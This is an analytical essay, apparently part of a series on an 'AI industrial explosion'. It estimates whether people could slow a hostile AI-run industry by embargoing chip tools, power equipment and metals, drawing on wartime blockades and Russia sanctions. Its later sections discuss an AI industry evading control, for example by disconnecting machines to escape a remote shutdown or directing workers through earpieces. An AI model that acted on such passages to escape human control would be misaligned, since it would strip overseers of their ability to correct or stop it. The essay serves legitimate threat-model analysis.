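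Suppose an AI-run industry uses a steady 100 gigawatts, about 3% of the world's electricity, and aims to double its supply within a year. The following illustrative estimate uses 2024 figures for world solar and battery output.

Patel says that PJM, a large American grid operator, aims for about 20% spare capacity and assumes that turbines produce 90% of their rated power. With those margins, which are reasonable for gas, an extra 100 gigawatts would need 100 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 133 gigawatts of power plants. About a third of a combined-cycle plant's output comes from its steam turbines, which leaves about 90 gigawatts of gas turbines. The plants would burn roughly 3–4% of the world's natural gas.

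This solar estimate assumes a sunny site where panels average 25% of their rated output and batteries supply the power for 14 hours a day. The batteries lose a tenth of the energy they take in, so they need about 1,560 gigawatt-hours a day to deliver 1,400. Another 1,000 gigawatt-hours a day goes straight from the panels to the factories. The panels must therefore average about 107 gigawatts, which requires around 425 gigawatts of rated capacity. This includes no reserve for cloudy weeks.

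| Equipment | Needed for an extra 100 gigawatts | World output in a year | What factories could make in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | 90 GW | About 60 GW or less | About 60 GW |
| Solar panels | 425 GW | About 600 GW | More than 1,100 GW |
| Batteries | 1,400 GWh | About 1,000 GWh | About 3,000 GWh |
| Inverters | 100–425 GW, depending on the design | Almost 600 GW | No figure |

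The gas option would take a year and a half of the world's output of large turbines, which other customers have already booked for years ahead. The solar option needs far more equipment, but the factories that make it have had a lot of spare capacity. Transformer supply is harder to estimate, but the world connects several hundred gigawatts of new power plants each year, so transformer makers could probably supply another 100 gigawatts if some other buyers waited.

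Even if everyone were willing to sell, the industry would soon need more power equipment than the world's factories could make. The next doubling would need 850 gigawatts of panels and 2,800 gigawatt-hours of batteries, which is nearly all they could make, and the one after that would need about twice what they could make. An industry growing this fast would have to build its own power equipment within two or three years anyway, so an embargo would mainly force it to start sooner.

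## What did cutting off inputs do to earlier economies?

Governments have often tried to weaken an enemy by cutting off something its factories needed. Most of the economies described here lost much less output than the attackers or their own leaders expected, but in the Second World War fuel shortages crippled Germany's armed forces and shipping losses crippled Japan's economy. None of these economies was growing nearly as fast as an AI-run industry might, so they are better evidence of how economies replace missing goods than of how withholding inputs would affect the time an industry takes to double in size.

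### Ball bearings

Ball bearings let the moving parts of engines, vehicles and machine tools turn with little friction. About half of Germany's came from factories around Schweinfurt, which American bombers attacked on 17 August 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), which drew on factory records and interviews with German officials, found that Schweinfurt's production in September 1943 was 35% of its earlier level. If the other factories maintained their output, Germany had lost about a third of its supply.

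A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers. They couldn't sustain such losses, so they left Schweinfurt alone for four months. Germany put one official in charge of the recovery, with first claim on workers and materials, and spread production over more sites. The bombs had damaged the buildings much more than the machines inside. Factories drew on large stocks, and engineers redesigned equipment to use other kinds of bearing. By autumn 1944 production had returned to its old level despite further raids. The Strategic Bombing Survey found no sign that the campaign had measurably affected essential war production.

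The economist Mancur Olson thought people should have expected this. As a VoxEU column on his work explains, German machines often had ball bearings where plain ones would have worked. Germany could save its remaining ball bearings for the machines that needed them, and move workers and equipment from less important industries to make more. Olson concluded that no good is essential in itself, only in certain uses. A sensible government moves resources around until the last dollar spent on bearings is worth about as much as the last dollar spent on anything else. He criticised planners who chose targets with fixed-recipe models like the one in the first two parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, because such models make every input look indispensable.

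Olson's other main example was British food. Before the Second World War, Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first months, yet people ate about as many calories as before. Farms grew more, and the government rationed many foods but never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war. Olson thought rich countries coped better because they had more inessential uses to give up.

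His argument, like Hulten's theorem, is limited to the last dollar's worth of a good. A country that loses a third of its bearings can give up the least important third of their uses, but if it lost nearly all of them, it would have to give up the most important uses too.

### Nitrates and rubber

Germany and the United States each lost a supply, couldn't make up for it just by using less, and had to build a new industry. Before 1914 Germany got roughly half of its nitrogen from Chilean saltpetre, which it used for fertiliser and explosives. The British blockade stopped these imports. The chemical company BASF had already opened a factory at Oppau in 1913 that made ammonia from the nitrogen in air. Stocks, including some the army captured in Antwerp, lasted until Oppau began turning ammonia into nitrate for explosives in 1915. A much larger ammonia plant opened at Leuna in 1917.

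German guns therefore kept firing, but farms went short of fertiliser. In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, a review of three centuries of cases, Broadberry and Harrison (2025) note that Germany lost three to five times as much food from its own farms as from imports. The army had taken the farms' men and horses, and war industries had taken their machinery and nitrates. Broadberry and Harrison call this shift of the burden onto civilians the "displacement effect". It made the blockade look less effective than it was, because the loss of nitrates mostly damaged harvests.

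The United States lost a larger share of its rubber when Japan conquered South-East Asia in early 1942. The conquest cut off 97% of its natural rubber supply, according to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026). About 70% of the country's rubber went into tyres, for which it had no good substitute. In April 1942 it had 634,000 long tons in stock (a long ton is slightly more than a tonne), enough for about ten months at the previous year's rate of use.

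Chemists already knew how to make synthetic rubber. Before the United States entered the war, *Time* reported that *Fortune* magazine expected synthetics to prevent a serious shortage. But the main type required butadiene, a gas with no other commercial use, so there was no existing supply to divert. Jesse Jones, who ran the government's lending agencies, had cancelled a plan for synthetic rubber plants in February 1941 to save money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant. The first was finished in April 1943.

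In the meantime, Americans had to make their tyres last. The Rubber Survey Committee, which advised the government in 1942, recommended a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour and an average of no more than 5,000 miles a year per car. It proposed rationing petrol mainly to save rubber. US rubber use fell by half in 1942 and didn't return to about 90% of its 1941 level until 1944. Replacing most of the lost supply therefore took around two years, even though the chemistry was known and no enemy could bomb the new plants.

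The programme might have taken longer if it had made all its butadiene from petroleum, as Standard Oil had planned. Petroleum would be cheaper in the long run, but the government later added plants that used alcohol, which could be made from surplus crops. The alcohol plants supplied three-quarters of the butadiene produced up to June 1944, while the three largest petroleum plants did not open until that year. An AI-run industry trying to replace an input quickly would have a similar reason to start with the method it could get working soonest.

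Field doesn't consider the programme a clear success. Manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost every product, and by the end of 1944 the United States had only 94,000 tons of natural rubber left. Field argues that the shortage lowered factory productivity and helped rule out an invasion of France in 1943. The claim about the invasion is hard to test, because the Allies were also short of landing craft. American military production still peaked in 1943, the worst year for rubber imports, so the loss of rubber, though damaging, didn't stop the country from arming.

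Field calculates that stockpiling enough natural rubber to replace all the synthetic rubber made during the war would have cost about $780 million, compared with over $2 billion for the synthetic programme. Together with the rubber already in stock, this would have lasted about two and a half years at the 1941 rate of use, but only about a year and a half in an industry whose use grew at 0.59 a year.

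### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's natural gas, and Germany had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and several co-authors predicted that if Russian gas stopped, Germany would produce 1–3% less in the first year than it otherwise would have.

Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6–12%. The head of BASF, a very large user of gas, asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their whole economy. The head of an industry-funded institute warned that 2.5 to 3 million more people could lose their jobs. The pessimists expected shortages to cascade from gas to glass, then to bottles, then to medicines.

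Russia cut deliveries sharply in June and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that German GDP still grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Moll and Schularick had helped write the Bachmann forecast, so they were judging their own work. The paper notes that GDP growth doesn't directly test the forecast, which was of a loss relative to what would have happened without the cut-off. But a 12% loss would mean that Germany had been heading for growth of around 12%, which nobody believed.

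The forecast was lower partly because gas made up only about 1% of German spending. Cost share alone can be misleading, as Baqaee and Farhi showed, so Bachmann's team added a correction:

Δ ln E ≈ s × Δ ln m + ½ × Δs × Δ ln m

Here E is the country's total real spending, m is the amount of gas it imports, s is gas's share of spending, and Δ means the change. The second half of the formula is a correction, which is large when buyers can't easily switch from gas, because they bid up the price and gas takes a growing share of their spending. The team's example was a 30% cut that raised the share from 1.2% to 4.8%. Since ln 0.7 is −0.36, the loss is 0.36 × (1.2% + 1.8%), or about 1%. The actual share rose from about 1% to about 4%.

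Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its usual consumption. Extra imports from countries such as Norway and the United States replaced 33 percentage points of that. Germans also used 20% less gas, which left some to store. Industry cut its use by 26%, partly by burning other fuels and importing goods that take a lot of gas to make. Output in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20%, but other industries' output declined only slightly, and Moll and colleagues found no evidence of a cascade.

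They also calculate that Germany could have managed if the gas had stopped in April 2022. Storage would have been about 25% full at the end of the winter, instead of 65%. This assumes Germany would have used as much gas as it actually did, and prices might have risen even higher. The adjustment was painful even without an April cutoff. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since at least 1950.

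The German case is good evidence that an economy need not shrink in proportion to a missing input. It is weaker evidence about what a complete embargo would do to an AI-run industry, because supplies from other countries replaced most of the Russian gas.

### German oil

The Allied attack on German oil tested Olson's argument with a much larger loss. Germany had little natural oil, and all its aviation fuel came from plants that made synthetic petrol. American bombers began attacking these plants in May 1944 and, with the British, had hit every major one by July. The Strategic Bombing Survey gives their monthly output:

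| Month in 1944 | Aviation fuel from synthetic plants |
|---|---|
| April | 175,000 tons |
| July | 30,000 tons |
| September | 5,000 tons |

Germany responded much as it had after Schweinfurt. It put another official in charge and assigned as many as 350,000 workers to repair the plants, disperse them and build new ones underground. Repairs were often quick. Leuna, by then Germany's largest synthetic oil plant, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid and reached 75% of capacity in early July.

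But this time the bombers kept returning. They attacked Leuna 22 times and dropped 18,000 tons of bombs on it, 50% more than in the whole ball-bearing campaign. From the first raid to the end of the war, the plant's output averaged 9% of capacity. Its huge, interconnected equipment was also harder to divide among small sites than the machinery in bearing factories.

Germany used up its fuel stocks in about six months. It cut pilot training and ran new aircraft engines for half an hour before use instead of two hours. In September 1944 its air force accepted 3,375 new fighters, the most in any month of the war, while aviation fuel output fell to 3% of its April level. Another fighter was worth very little without fuel, so a dollar's worth of aircraft was now worth less than a dollar's worth of petrol. Germany couldn't correct this by moving resources into fuel production, because each time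 workers repaired a fuel plant, bombers attacked it again. Early in 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks to stop the Russians at the Vistula, but the tanks ran out of petrol and the Russians overran them.

Olson himself accepted that substitution for oil was limited. Germany was already using synthetic oil to replace imports, and fuel had been short throughout the war, so few easy savings remained. Germany also lost Romania's oil, the main alternative, when Soviet troops arrived there in August.

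The size of the cut also mattered a great deal. The table uses the production function introduced earlier and assumes that the missing input makes up 1% of costs, as gas did in Germany. Moll and colleagues give the 2.7% figure, and the others are illustrative calculations with the same formula.

| Supply lost | Comparable case | Output lost, elasticity 0.05 | Output lost, elasticity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
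| 20% | Gas that Germany did without in 2022–23 | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 41% | Russian gas, had nothing replaced it | 25% | 8% |
| 97% | German aviation fuel by September 1944 | 96% | 95% |

A little flexibility almost eliminates the damage from a small cut but hardly helps with a nearly complete one. This is how the oil campaign could succeed even though Olson was right about Schweinfurt. A planner should usually cut one input almost completely rather than several by a fifth.

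Unlike the loss of gas in 2022, the oil raids also caused cascading shortages of other inputs. An attack on a plant such as Leuna, which had been built to overcome an earlier blockade, could cut off several inputs at once. The oil plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen, and monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to 20,000 by the end of 1944. The army began filling shells partly with rock salt. Synthetic rubber production fell to a sixth of its wartime peak because the rubber plants depended on gases from the oil plants.

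### Japanese shipping

Japan depended on ships for oil, iron ore, the bauxite it made into aluminium, and much of its good coking coal. It began the Second World War with about 6 million tons of merchant ships and built, captured or requisitioned another 4 million. By the end, the Allies had sunk or disabled most of this tonnage, with submarines causing more than half the losses. The usable fleet was little more than a tenth of its original size.

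The blockade took years to reduce Japan's weapons production. Aircraft output rose from about 640 a month early in the war to 2,572 in September 1944, because planners took steel away from tanks, trucks and civilian uses. Shipbuilding used 35% of the country's steel as yards tried to replace lost ships. Stocks of materials and unfinished goods delayed the effect further, but they ran out, and overall war production began falling in November 1944, nearly three years after Pearl Harbor.

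Japan's imports of coal and iron ore had fallen by two-thirds by mid-1944, and ore imports stopped in March 1945. Steel output had peaked at 7.8 million tons in 1943, but the Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that Japan could have made no more than 1.5 million tons a year from its own materials. It also estimates that the loss of imports would have left war production 40–50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945, even without the bombing of Japan's cities.

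The last estimate describes something that didn't happen, so it is less certain than the production records. It also comes from investigators on the winning side, though they called other campaigns failures. Broadberry and Harrison agree that the blockade badly damaged Japan's economy but doubt that it could have forced a surrender by itself.

Losing shipping was worse than losing any one material because Japan couldn't make up for missing ore by importing more of something else. By the last months of the war, its convoys and detours had also reduced the freight each remaining ship moved by 43%.

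### Buying up tungsten and chromium

The Allies also tried to deny Germany metals by buying them first. Most of Germany's tungsten, which it used in cutting tools and armour-piercing shells, came from neutral Portugal and Spain. Britain and the United States bought ore there, often without needing it, and by late 1941 the price in Portugal had risen more than tenfold. This raised Germany's costs, but the high price also encouraged more people to dig for tungsten, and some of the extra ore went to Germany.

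Direct pressure worked better. The United States stopped oil shipments to Spain in early 1944, and in May Spain agreed to sell Germany only small amounts of tungsten. Portugal banned tungsten exports in June. By then Germany had already largely given up tungsten shells to save the metal for tools, as Olson would have predicted.

Chromium makes steel harder and more resistant to rust. Britain bought most of Turkey's chromium until early 1943, after which Turkey sold large amounts to Germany. In late 1943 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, warned Hitler that losing supplies from the Balkans and Turkey would end the most important weapons production within about ten months. Turkey stopped its exports in April 1944 under Allied pressure. Germany surrendered about a year later, but by then bombing and invasion had wrecked so much of its industry that nobody can tell whether Speer was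 right. In Japan, however, shortages of alloy metals including chromium began to reduce aircraft engine production in mid-1944.

Buying a metal to keep it from an enemy is most useful when mines can't quickly produce more. It also helps if the buyer controls something the seller needs, as the United States controlled Spain's oil supply.

### What made the difference

| Input | Supply lost | Time to replace it | Effect on output |
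|---|---|---|---|
| Ball bearings, Germany, 1943 | About a third | About a year | None measurable on essential war production |
| Nitrates, Germany, 1914 | About half | Under a year for explosives | Explosives production continued, but harvests fell |
| Natural rubber, United States, 1942 | 97% | About two years | War production rose, at a higher cost |
| Russian gas, Germany, 2022 | 41% of consumption | Months, mostly through other imports | GDP fell 0.4% in the worst quarter |
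| Aviation fuel, Germany, 1944 | 97% | Not replaced | Aircraft and pilot training halted or cut back |
| Shipping, Japan, 1942–45 | Nearly 90% of the original fleet | Not replaced | War production fell from late 1944 |

Only a nearly complete cut had a crippling effect, and even that wasn't always enough. The United States withstood losing as large a share of its natural rubber as Germany lost of its aviation fuel. It had ten months' stock, a known substitute and factories that Japan couldn't reach, while Germany had about six months of fuel and had to rebuild its plants under attack. Stocks helped most when they lasted until a replacement was ready, so a sudden cut was more dangerous for a buyer that had stored little.

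Wide use makes an input a good target only if most of its uses are hard to give up. Germany used ball bearings in so many machines that it found plenty of places to save them, whereas Japan needed ships for almost everything it made.

The need for repeated attacks is partly specific to bombing. An embargo keeps working without them as long as every seller takes part, but it lets the buyer build plants undisturbed to make a replacement. The United States did this with rubber, and Germany did it with nitrates. To prevent it, an attacker has to block the materials and machines for the replacement plants, or destroy the plants.

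By these standards, EUV machines would be a strong choice of input to withhold. Withholding new chips would do less damage at first, because an AI-run industry could make its existing chips last, as Americans did with their tyres.

When inputs ran short in wartime, governments took them from farms, shops and private motorists. But an AI-run industry that reinvested nearly everything would have little consumption to cut, so it would have to save inputs mainly by building fewer new factories. Withholding inputs could therefore slow the industry's growth long before it threatened its survival.

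Broadberry and Harrison find no quick success from economic pressure in any of their cases, and no long war that it won without fighting. An embargo can also provoke an attack. When the United States restricted Japan's oil supply in 1941, Japan had about 43 million barrels in storage and produced almost no oil itself. Its leaders chose to attack Pearl Harbor and seize the oilfields of South-East Asia while they still had fuel for their ships.

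## Could people keep these inputs out of its hands?

An embargo works only while every seller keeps to it, so it is easier to maintain when there are few sellers. ASML assembles EUV machines in the Netherlands from parts that include American light sources and German lasers and mirrors. Nobody else makes good enough versions of these parts, so any one of the three countries could stop the production of new machines. ASML has warned investors that without optics from the German company Zeiss it would "effectively cease" to be able to do business, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on selling chip tools to China. An embargo on electrical transformers would be harder to maintain because dozens of makers would all have to refuse to sell.

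The table lists the main suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* names ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix among the companies that dominate their parts of the chip supply chain. The five toolmakers in the second row have 80–85% of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

| Input | Who would have to refuse | How the ban could fail |
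|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Any one of the Netherlands (ASML), Germany (Zeiss, Trumpf) or the United States (Cymer) | A chipmaker hands over machines it already owns |
| Other advanced chip tools | United States (Applied Materials, Lam, KLA), Japan (Tokyo Electron) and the Netherlands (ASML) | Chinese toolmakers sell most types except lithography |
| Leading-edge chips and memory | Taiwan (TSMC), South Korea (Samsung, SK Hynix) and the United States (Intel, Micron) | Dealers resell chips |
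| Rare earth magnets | China | China sells |
| Specialty metals | Differs by metal; China for gallium and tungsten | Traders and scrap dealers sell |
| Power equipment | United States, Germany and Japan for large turbines; China for solar panels and batteries | Any of dozens of other makers sells |

A government that relied on AI systems to run its power grid, hospitals or army might break the embargo for fear of losing them, even if it didn't want the AI side to win. Other governments could threaten it with sanctions, but it might fear those less than a blackout.

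### How well sanctions have held

Russia is the best recent example of a large economy under export controls. The countries that imposed them had supplied about half of its imports in 2021, according to OSW's *A game of cat and mouse*. By June 2024, EU exports of machinery to Russia had fallen to a tenth of their level three years earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found, but countries outside the sanctions were importing much more of what Russia used to buy from the EU.

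Much of this trade went through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and the new routes opened within months of the invasion. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov) also describes a simpler method, in which exporters sent goods through Russia to a neighbouring country, where they never arrived. *Dodging Trade Sanctions?* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner, 2025) found that after the war began, countries friendly to Russia were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods to Russia. Western exports of such goods to the friendly countries also rose. According to OSW, governments outside the coalition didn't officially approve of the evasion but usually acted against it only under pressure.

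Many of the restricted goods still reached Russia. Klement's *Sanctions against Russia worked… sort of* summarises a 2025 study by Egorov and colleagues, which estimated that after rerouting and substitution, Russian manufacturing lost only about 10% of its imported inputs, while science and technology lost about 30%. Evasion did make imports more expensive, but CEPII (2025), a French research centre, puts the rise in Russian import prices at only 12%.

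An embargo that leaked this much would barely reduce an AI-run industry's output at first. If the industry lost 30% of an input that makes up 1% of its costs, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, its output would fall by about 2% under the production function used earlier. But smuggling would have to grow with the industry to keep the loss that small. If the industry grew at a rate of 0.59 a year and smuggling stayed constant, smugglers who met 70% of its needs this year would meet only about 40% next year and 20% the year after.

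Sanctions are weaker when some countries stay out, and also when members keep trading some goods. *The value of coalitions*, a paper in Economic Policy, uses a trade model to compare actual sanctions with stricter ones. The coalition against Russia caused 57.8% of the economic loss it would have caused if every country had joined, but only 16.3% of the loss from a complete embargo. The goods that members kept trading therefore weakened the sanctions more than the missing countries did. For Iran the figures were 38.9% and 47%, so the missing countries mattered slightly more.

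Researchers have disagreed about whether large coalitions make sanctions more effective. Drezner, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, noted that repeated statistical tests had found either no link or a negative link between cooperation and success. Drezner argued that this happens because members agree to sanctions and then break their promises. Bapat and Morgan, in *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered*, used a newer set of cases and found that multilateral sanctions work more often than unilateral ones. Both studies count sanctions as successful when the target gives way politically, which is different from keeping machines out of a factory.

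The political scientist Bryan Early's findings are more useful here because they concern evasion. In Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014), Early reports that UN sanctions did little to stop UN members from breaking them, while those of smaller organisations such as the EU did better. A firm agreement among the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States might therefore do more to withhold chips and chip tools than a resolution that every country signed.

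Even that group would have trouble agreeing. The MATCH Act would let the United States impose its controls on allied companies if their governments didn't match them in time. It would do so through a rule that covers foreign products containing American technology. In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), McGuire, a former White House official, told Congress that the rule could reach practically every chip tool in the world, because each contains chips made with American equipment. The Dutch trade minister replied in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

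The Dutch parliament has since written to Congress to argue that the bill would undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). This dispute is between close allies who already agree about withholding EUV machines. An open war with an AI-run industry would probably push governments to agree faster, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in 2022, when Western governments announced broad export controls within days.

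### Noticing the conflict in time

A conflict with an AI-run industry might be much harder to recognise than Russia's invasion was, because an industry preparing for an embargo would order a lot of machines, and so would one that was simply growing.

If people recognised the conflict two years late, and deliveries had kept pace with an industry growing at 0.59 a year, the industry would have more than three times as much equipment as it would have had under a prompt embargo. Some of that equipment would be stock for later use, though a fast-growing industry uses up its stocks quickly.

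When sellers restrict exports at different times, a buyer can stockpile a lot in the meantime, as China has done with chipmaking machines. The United States tightened its controls in October 2022, but the Dutch didn't extend theirs to more of the immersion DUV machines until September 2024. McGuire told Congress that China bought 15 to 20 of these machines a year in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that those 90 alone could process several million wafers of 7-nanometre chips, which must assume that the machines run almost constantly. China now has about 343 immersion machines from ASML, according to a consultancy's estimate cited in Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

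Companies also gain when their own government is slower than others to restrict exports. McGuire cites the House Select Committee's finding that between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese firms that American toolmakers weren't allowed to supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only half.

### Machines that still need their maker

People can stop maintaining a machine they have delivered, even though they can't take it back. ASML has about 10,000 support staff working around the clock on thousands of machines, according to its *Customer support* page. Service and upgrades brought in 28% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Faisal reports, though customers can do without many of the upgrades.

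The American Enterprise Institute says DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does it on site in China. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep the machines running without ASML. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) claims more cautiously that ending service could make Huawei's machines obsolete within a few years. All three want governments to ban the service, so they have reason to emphasise how much China needs it.

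The withdrawal of American engineers from China's advanced chip factories in 2022 was a partial test of withholding outside help. SMIC's most advanced factory kept running, expanded and improved its yields. McGuire credits the tools and maintenance that other countries still provided, which is probably right for lithography. But the factory also had American machines, and three years without their makers' help evidently didn't ruin it.

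Losing ASML's help would probably be worse. *Increasing Chip Availability Through a New After-Sales Service Supply Concept at ASML* (2022) reports that better planning of spare parts and tools cut the number of extremely long breakdowns by 20%, saving chipmakers an estimated €1.5 billion a year. If where ASML keeps its spare parts matters that much, getting no new ones would presumably matter far more. An industry with hundreds of machines could strip some to repair others, but one with ten EUV machines would soon run short of machines to strip.

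Skills are easier to transfer than parts. TRUMPF, which makes the lasers in EUV machines, trains ASML's staff to do over 95% of the service work on those lasers without TRUMPF's help. An AI that had advised those technicians for years might know most of what they know, and would mainly lack parts and knowledge of rare faults.

ASML may also be able to switch machines off. NL Times (2024) cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that ASML had assured officials it could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. An AI-run industry could try to prevent this by disconnecting its machines, but it would then lose ASML's updates. A shutdown would be most useful if people carried it out before the industry expected it.

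Governments have hesitated to use this power. In August 2024 the Dutch government was reportedly about to let some of ASML's licences to service machines in China expire (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*). Over a year later, McGuire said that America's allies still largely allowed such servicing.

### Who would be running the suppliers' factories?

People could own a factory without being able to run it. Leading-edge chip factories already need staff mainly to maintain machines and solve problems. TSMC expected its first three Arizona factories to cost about $65 billion and employ about 6,000 people, or one for every $11 million. Mines are also moving toward small workforces. Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine in Australia, which opened in 2022 and uses driverless trucks, can produce 43 million tonnes of iron ore a year with about 600 permanent staff.

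The remaining workers are hard to replace. In a debate with Cotra, Lee says that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects chipmakers to train AI on this knowledge. Labour shortages give them another reason to do so, as the Semiconductor Industry Association projects that 39% of technician jobs in chip factories could be vacant by 2030.

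People might lose control of the factories well before robots replaced the workers. Cotra describes workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But it would take tens of millions of workers, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Such workers could still walk out, but they might not know how to run the factory afterwards, or who was receiving its products.

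Stopping a factory takes far fewer people than running one, so owners who controlled a factory's electricity could still keep its output from the AI-run industry, though they would lose that output too.

### What an embargo would cost the people imposing it

A supplier may lose fairly little money by refusing to sell to one customer if others are waiting. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five largest toolmakers sold China $38 billion worth of products and services in 2024, 39% of their revenue. But some of them admitted they didn't need the Chinese market for long-term growth, and ASML now has more orders than it can fill. Chips and magnets withheld from an AI-run industry would likewise be available to people, perhaps at lower prices.

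Destroying or shutting down a supplier would do far more harm, because hospitals and armies buy from the same factories as everyone else. Missiles need chips and rare earth magnets. MRI scanners need helium to cool their magnets, and the contrast agent that doctors inject for many scans contains gadolinium, a rare earth whose export China already controls. Governments could reserve stocks for these uses, which need little compared with data centres and cars, but they would have to do so in advance.

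People who withheld these inputs could be hurt most by losing what the AI-run industry sold them in return. Europe paid higher prices after it lost Russian gas, as CEPII notes. An industry that supplied as much of the world's manufacturing as China does could do much more damage by refusing to sell. According to Faisal, some observers already expect Washington to keep allowing ASML to service Chinese machines if the MATCH Act passes, because a sharp fall in Chinese chip output could raise prices worldwide.

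### Would the advantage last?

The World Economic Forum article gives reasons to think people could withhold these inputs. Decades of specialisation have made companies such as ASML and TSMC indispensable, and they keep improving while others try to copy them. China has spent $150 billion, partly on trying to reproduce ASML's technology, and is still several generations behind. McGuire says the lead over China in chipmaking grew from two generations in 2019 to three in 2025.

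This is a good argument about a commercial race, but an AI-run industry could fall far behind and still make enough chips to run its mines and factories. The lead would then give people little leverage.

China's progress with older machines is less comforting. A 2015 plan called for China to make its own immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The first immersion machines entered production only about a year late, though in tiny numbers. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, the bank UBS expects China to make them in high volume within two to five years but doesn't expect it to match ASML's best machines before 2030.

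The export controls probably sped up this progress, as CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues. But *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, found that China had advanced most with unrestricted equipment. Continuing to sell may therefore also erode the suppliers' advantage, since buyers learn from the machines they own.

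People would probably have the most leverage while the AI-run industry was small, had few machines in stock and still depended on factories that people knew how to run. But at that stage governments would also have the least evidence of a conflict, and withholding inputs would lose their companies a fast-growing customer.

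## Would denial buy more time than a surge in human production?

If an AI-run industry were growing faster than human industry, people could try to slow it by denying it inputs, or they could rapidly increase their own production. Either would delay when the AI-run industry's output overtook theirs, so the two options can be compared by the length of that delay.

This comparison uses a simple model that doesn't come from any published study. Human output stays flat unless there is a surge. The industry's output doubles every T years and starts N doublings behind, so it catches up with human output after N × T years. At Binder's slower growth estimate, T is about 1.2 years. An industry that starts at half of human output (N = 1) catches up in 1.2 years, and one that starts at about 3% (N = 5) catches up in six years.

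### What a surge buys

If people multiply their output by k, the industry has to double log₂k more times to catch up:

delay = T × log₂k

A fourfold surge in human production equals two doublings, so with a doubling time T of 1.2 years, it delays the point at which the AI-run industry catches up by 2.4 years. A tenfold surge equals about 3.3 doublings and delays it by about 4 years. The delay is the same however far behind the industry starts.

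The Second World War gives some idea of how large k could be. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces estimates of the value of each country's combat munitions output in 1944 American prices. American output rose from $1.5 billion in 1940 to $42 billion in 1944, a 28-fold increase, while British and Soviet output roughly tripled. *The Volume Of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937-1944* (Harrison, 1989) put the Soviet increase at fourfold using Soviet prices.

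The table turns these increases, and Forethought's guess about AI-directed human labour, into delays.

| Surge | Multiple (k) | Delay if T is 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|
| American GDP, 1940–44 | 1.6 | 0.8 years |
| German combat munitions, 1940–44 | 2.8 | 1.8 years |
| British combat munitions, 1940–44 | 3.1 | 2.0 years |
| Soviet munitions, 1940–44 | 3.2–4 | 2.0–2.4 years |
| Human labour directed by AI | 10 | 4.0 years |
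| American combat munitions, 1940–44 | 28 | 5.8 years |

The United States managed a 28-fold rise mainly because it started with a small arms industry. Its military spending rose from 2% of national income in 1940 to 42% in 1944 (Harrison 1998, *The economics of World War II*). Germany was already spending 40% in 1940, so it had much less left to convert.

Total output grew far less than munitions output. American GDP rose 1.6-fold, helped by factories and workers that had been idle before the war. British and German GDP rose by about a tenth, and Soviet GDP fell. A fourfold surge is realistic for weapons but far beyond what any of these countries achieved for its whole economy. If the race is for total output, repeating the American war effort would gain about ten months.

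Forethought's tenfold figure does refer to total physical output. It combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from people moving from office work to manual work. But these gains depend on AI to direct the workers, plan production and take over the vacated office jobs. People at war with an AI-run industry might not trust any AI that much. And if they had relied on AI this way for years before the conflict, they would already have gained most of the increase before it began.

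A surge also takes time. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945) says that in May 1940 people thought President Roosevelt's request for the capacity to build 50,000 planes was far-fetched. American factories built 96,000 in 1944. But for the first 20 months after the country entered the war, more items were behind schedule than on schedule. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* puts the peak of munitions output in late 1943 and early 1944, more than three years after the build-up began.

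Suppose a fourfold surge takes four years, with human output doubling every two. An AI-run industry that starts at 3% of human output is still far behind when the surge ends, so the surge delays it by the full 2.4 years. One that starts at half overtakes human output after three years, before the surge has finished, so the delay is only 1.8 years.

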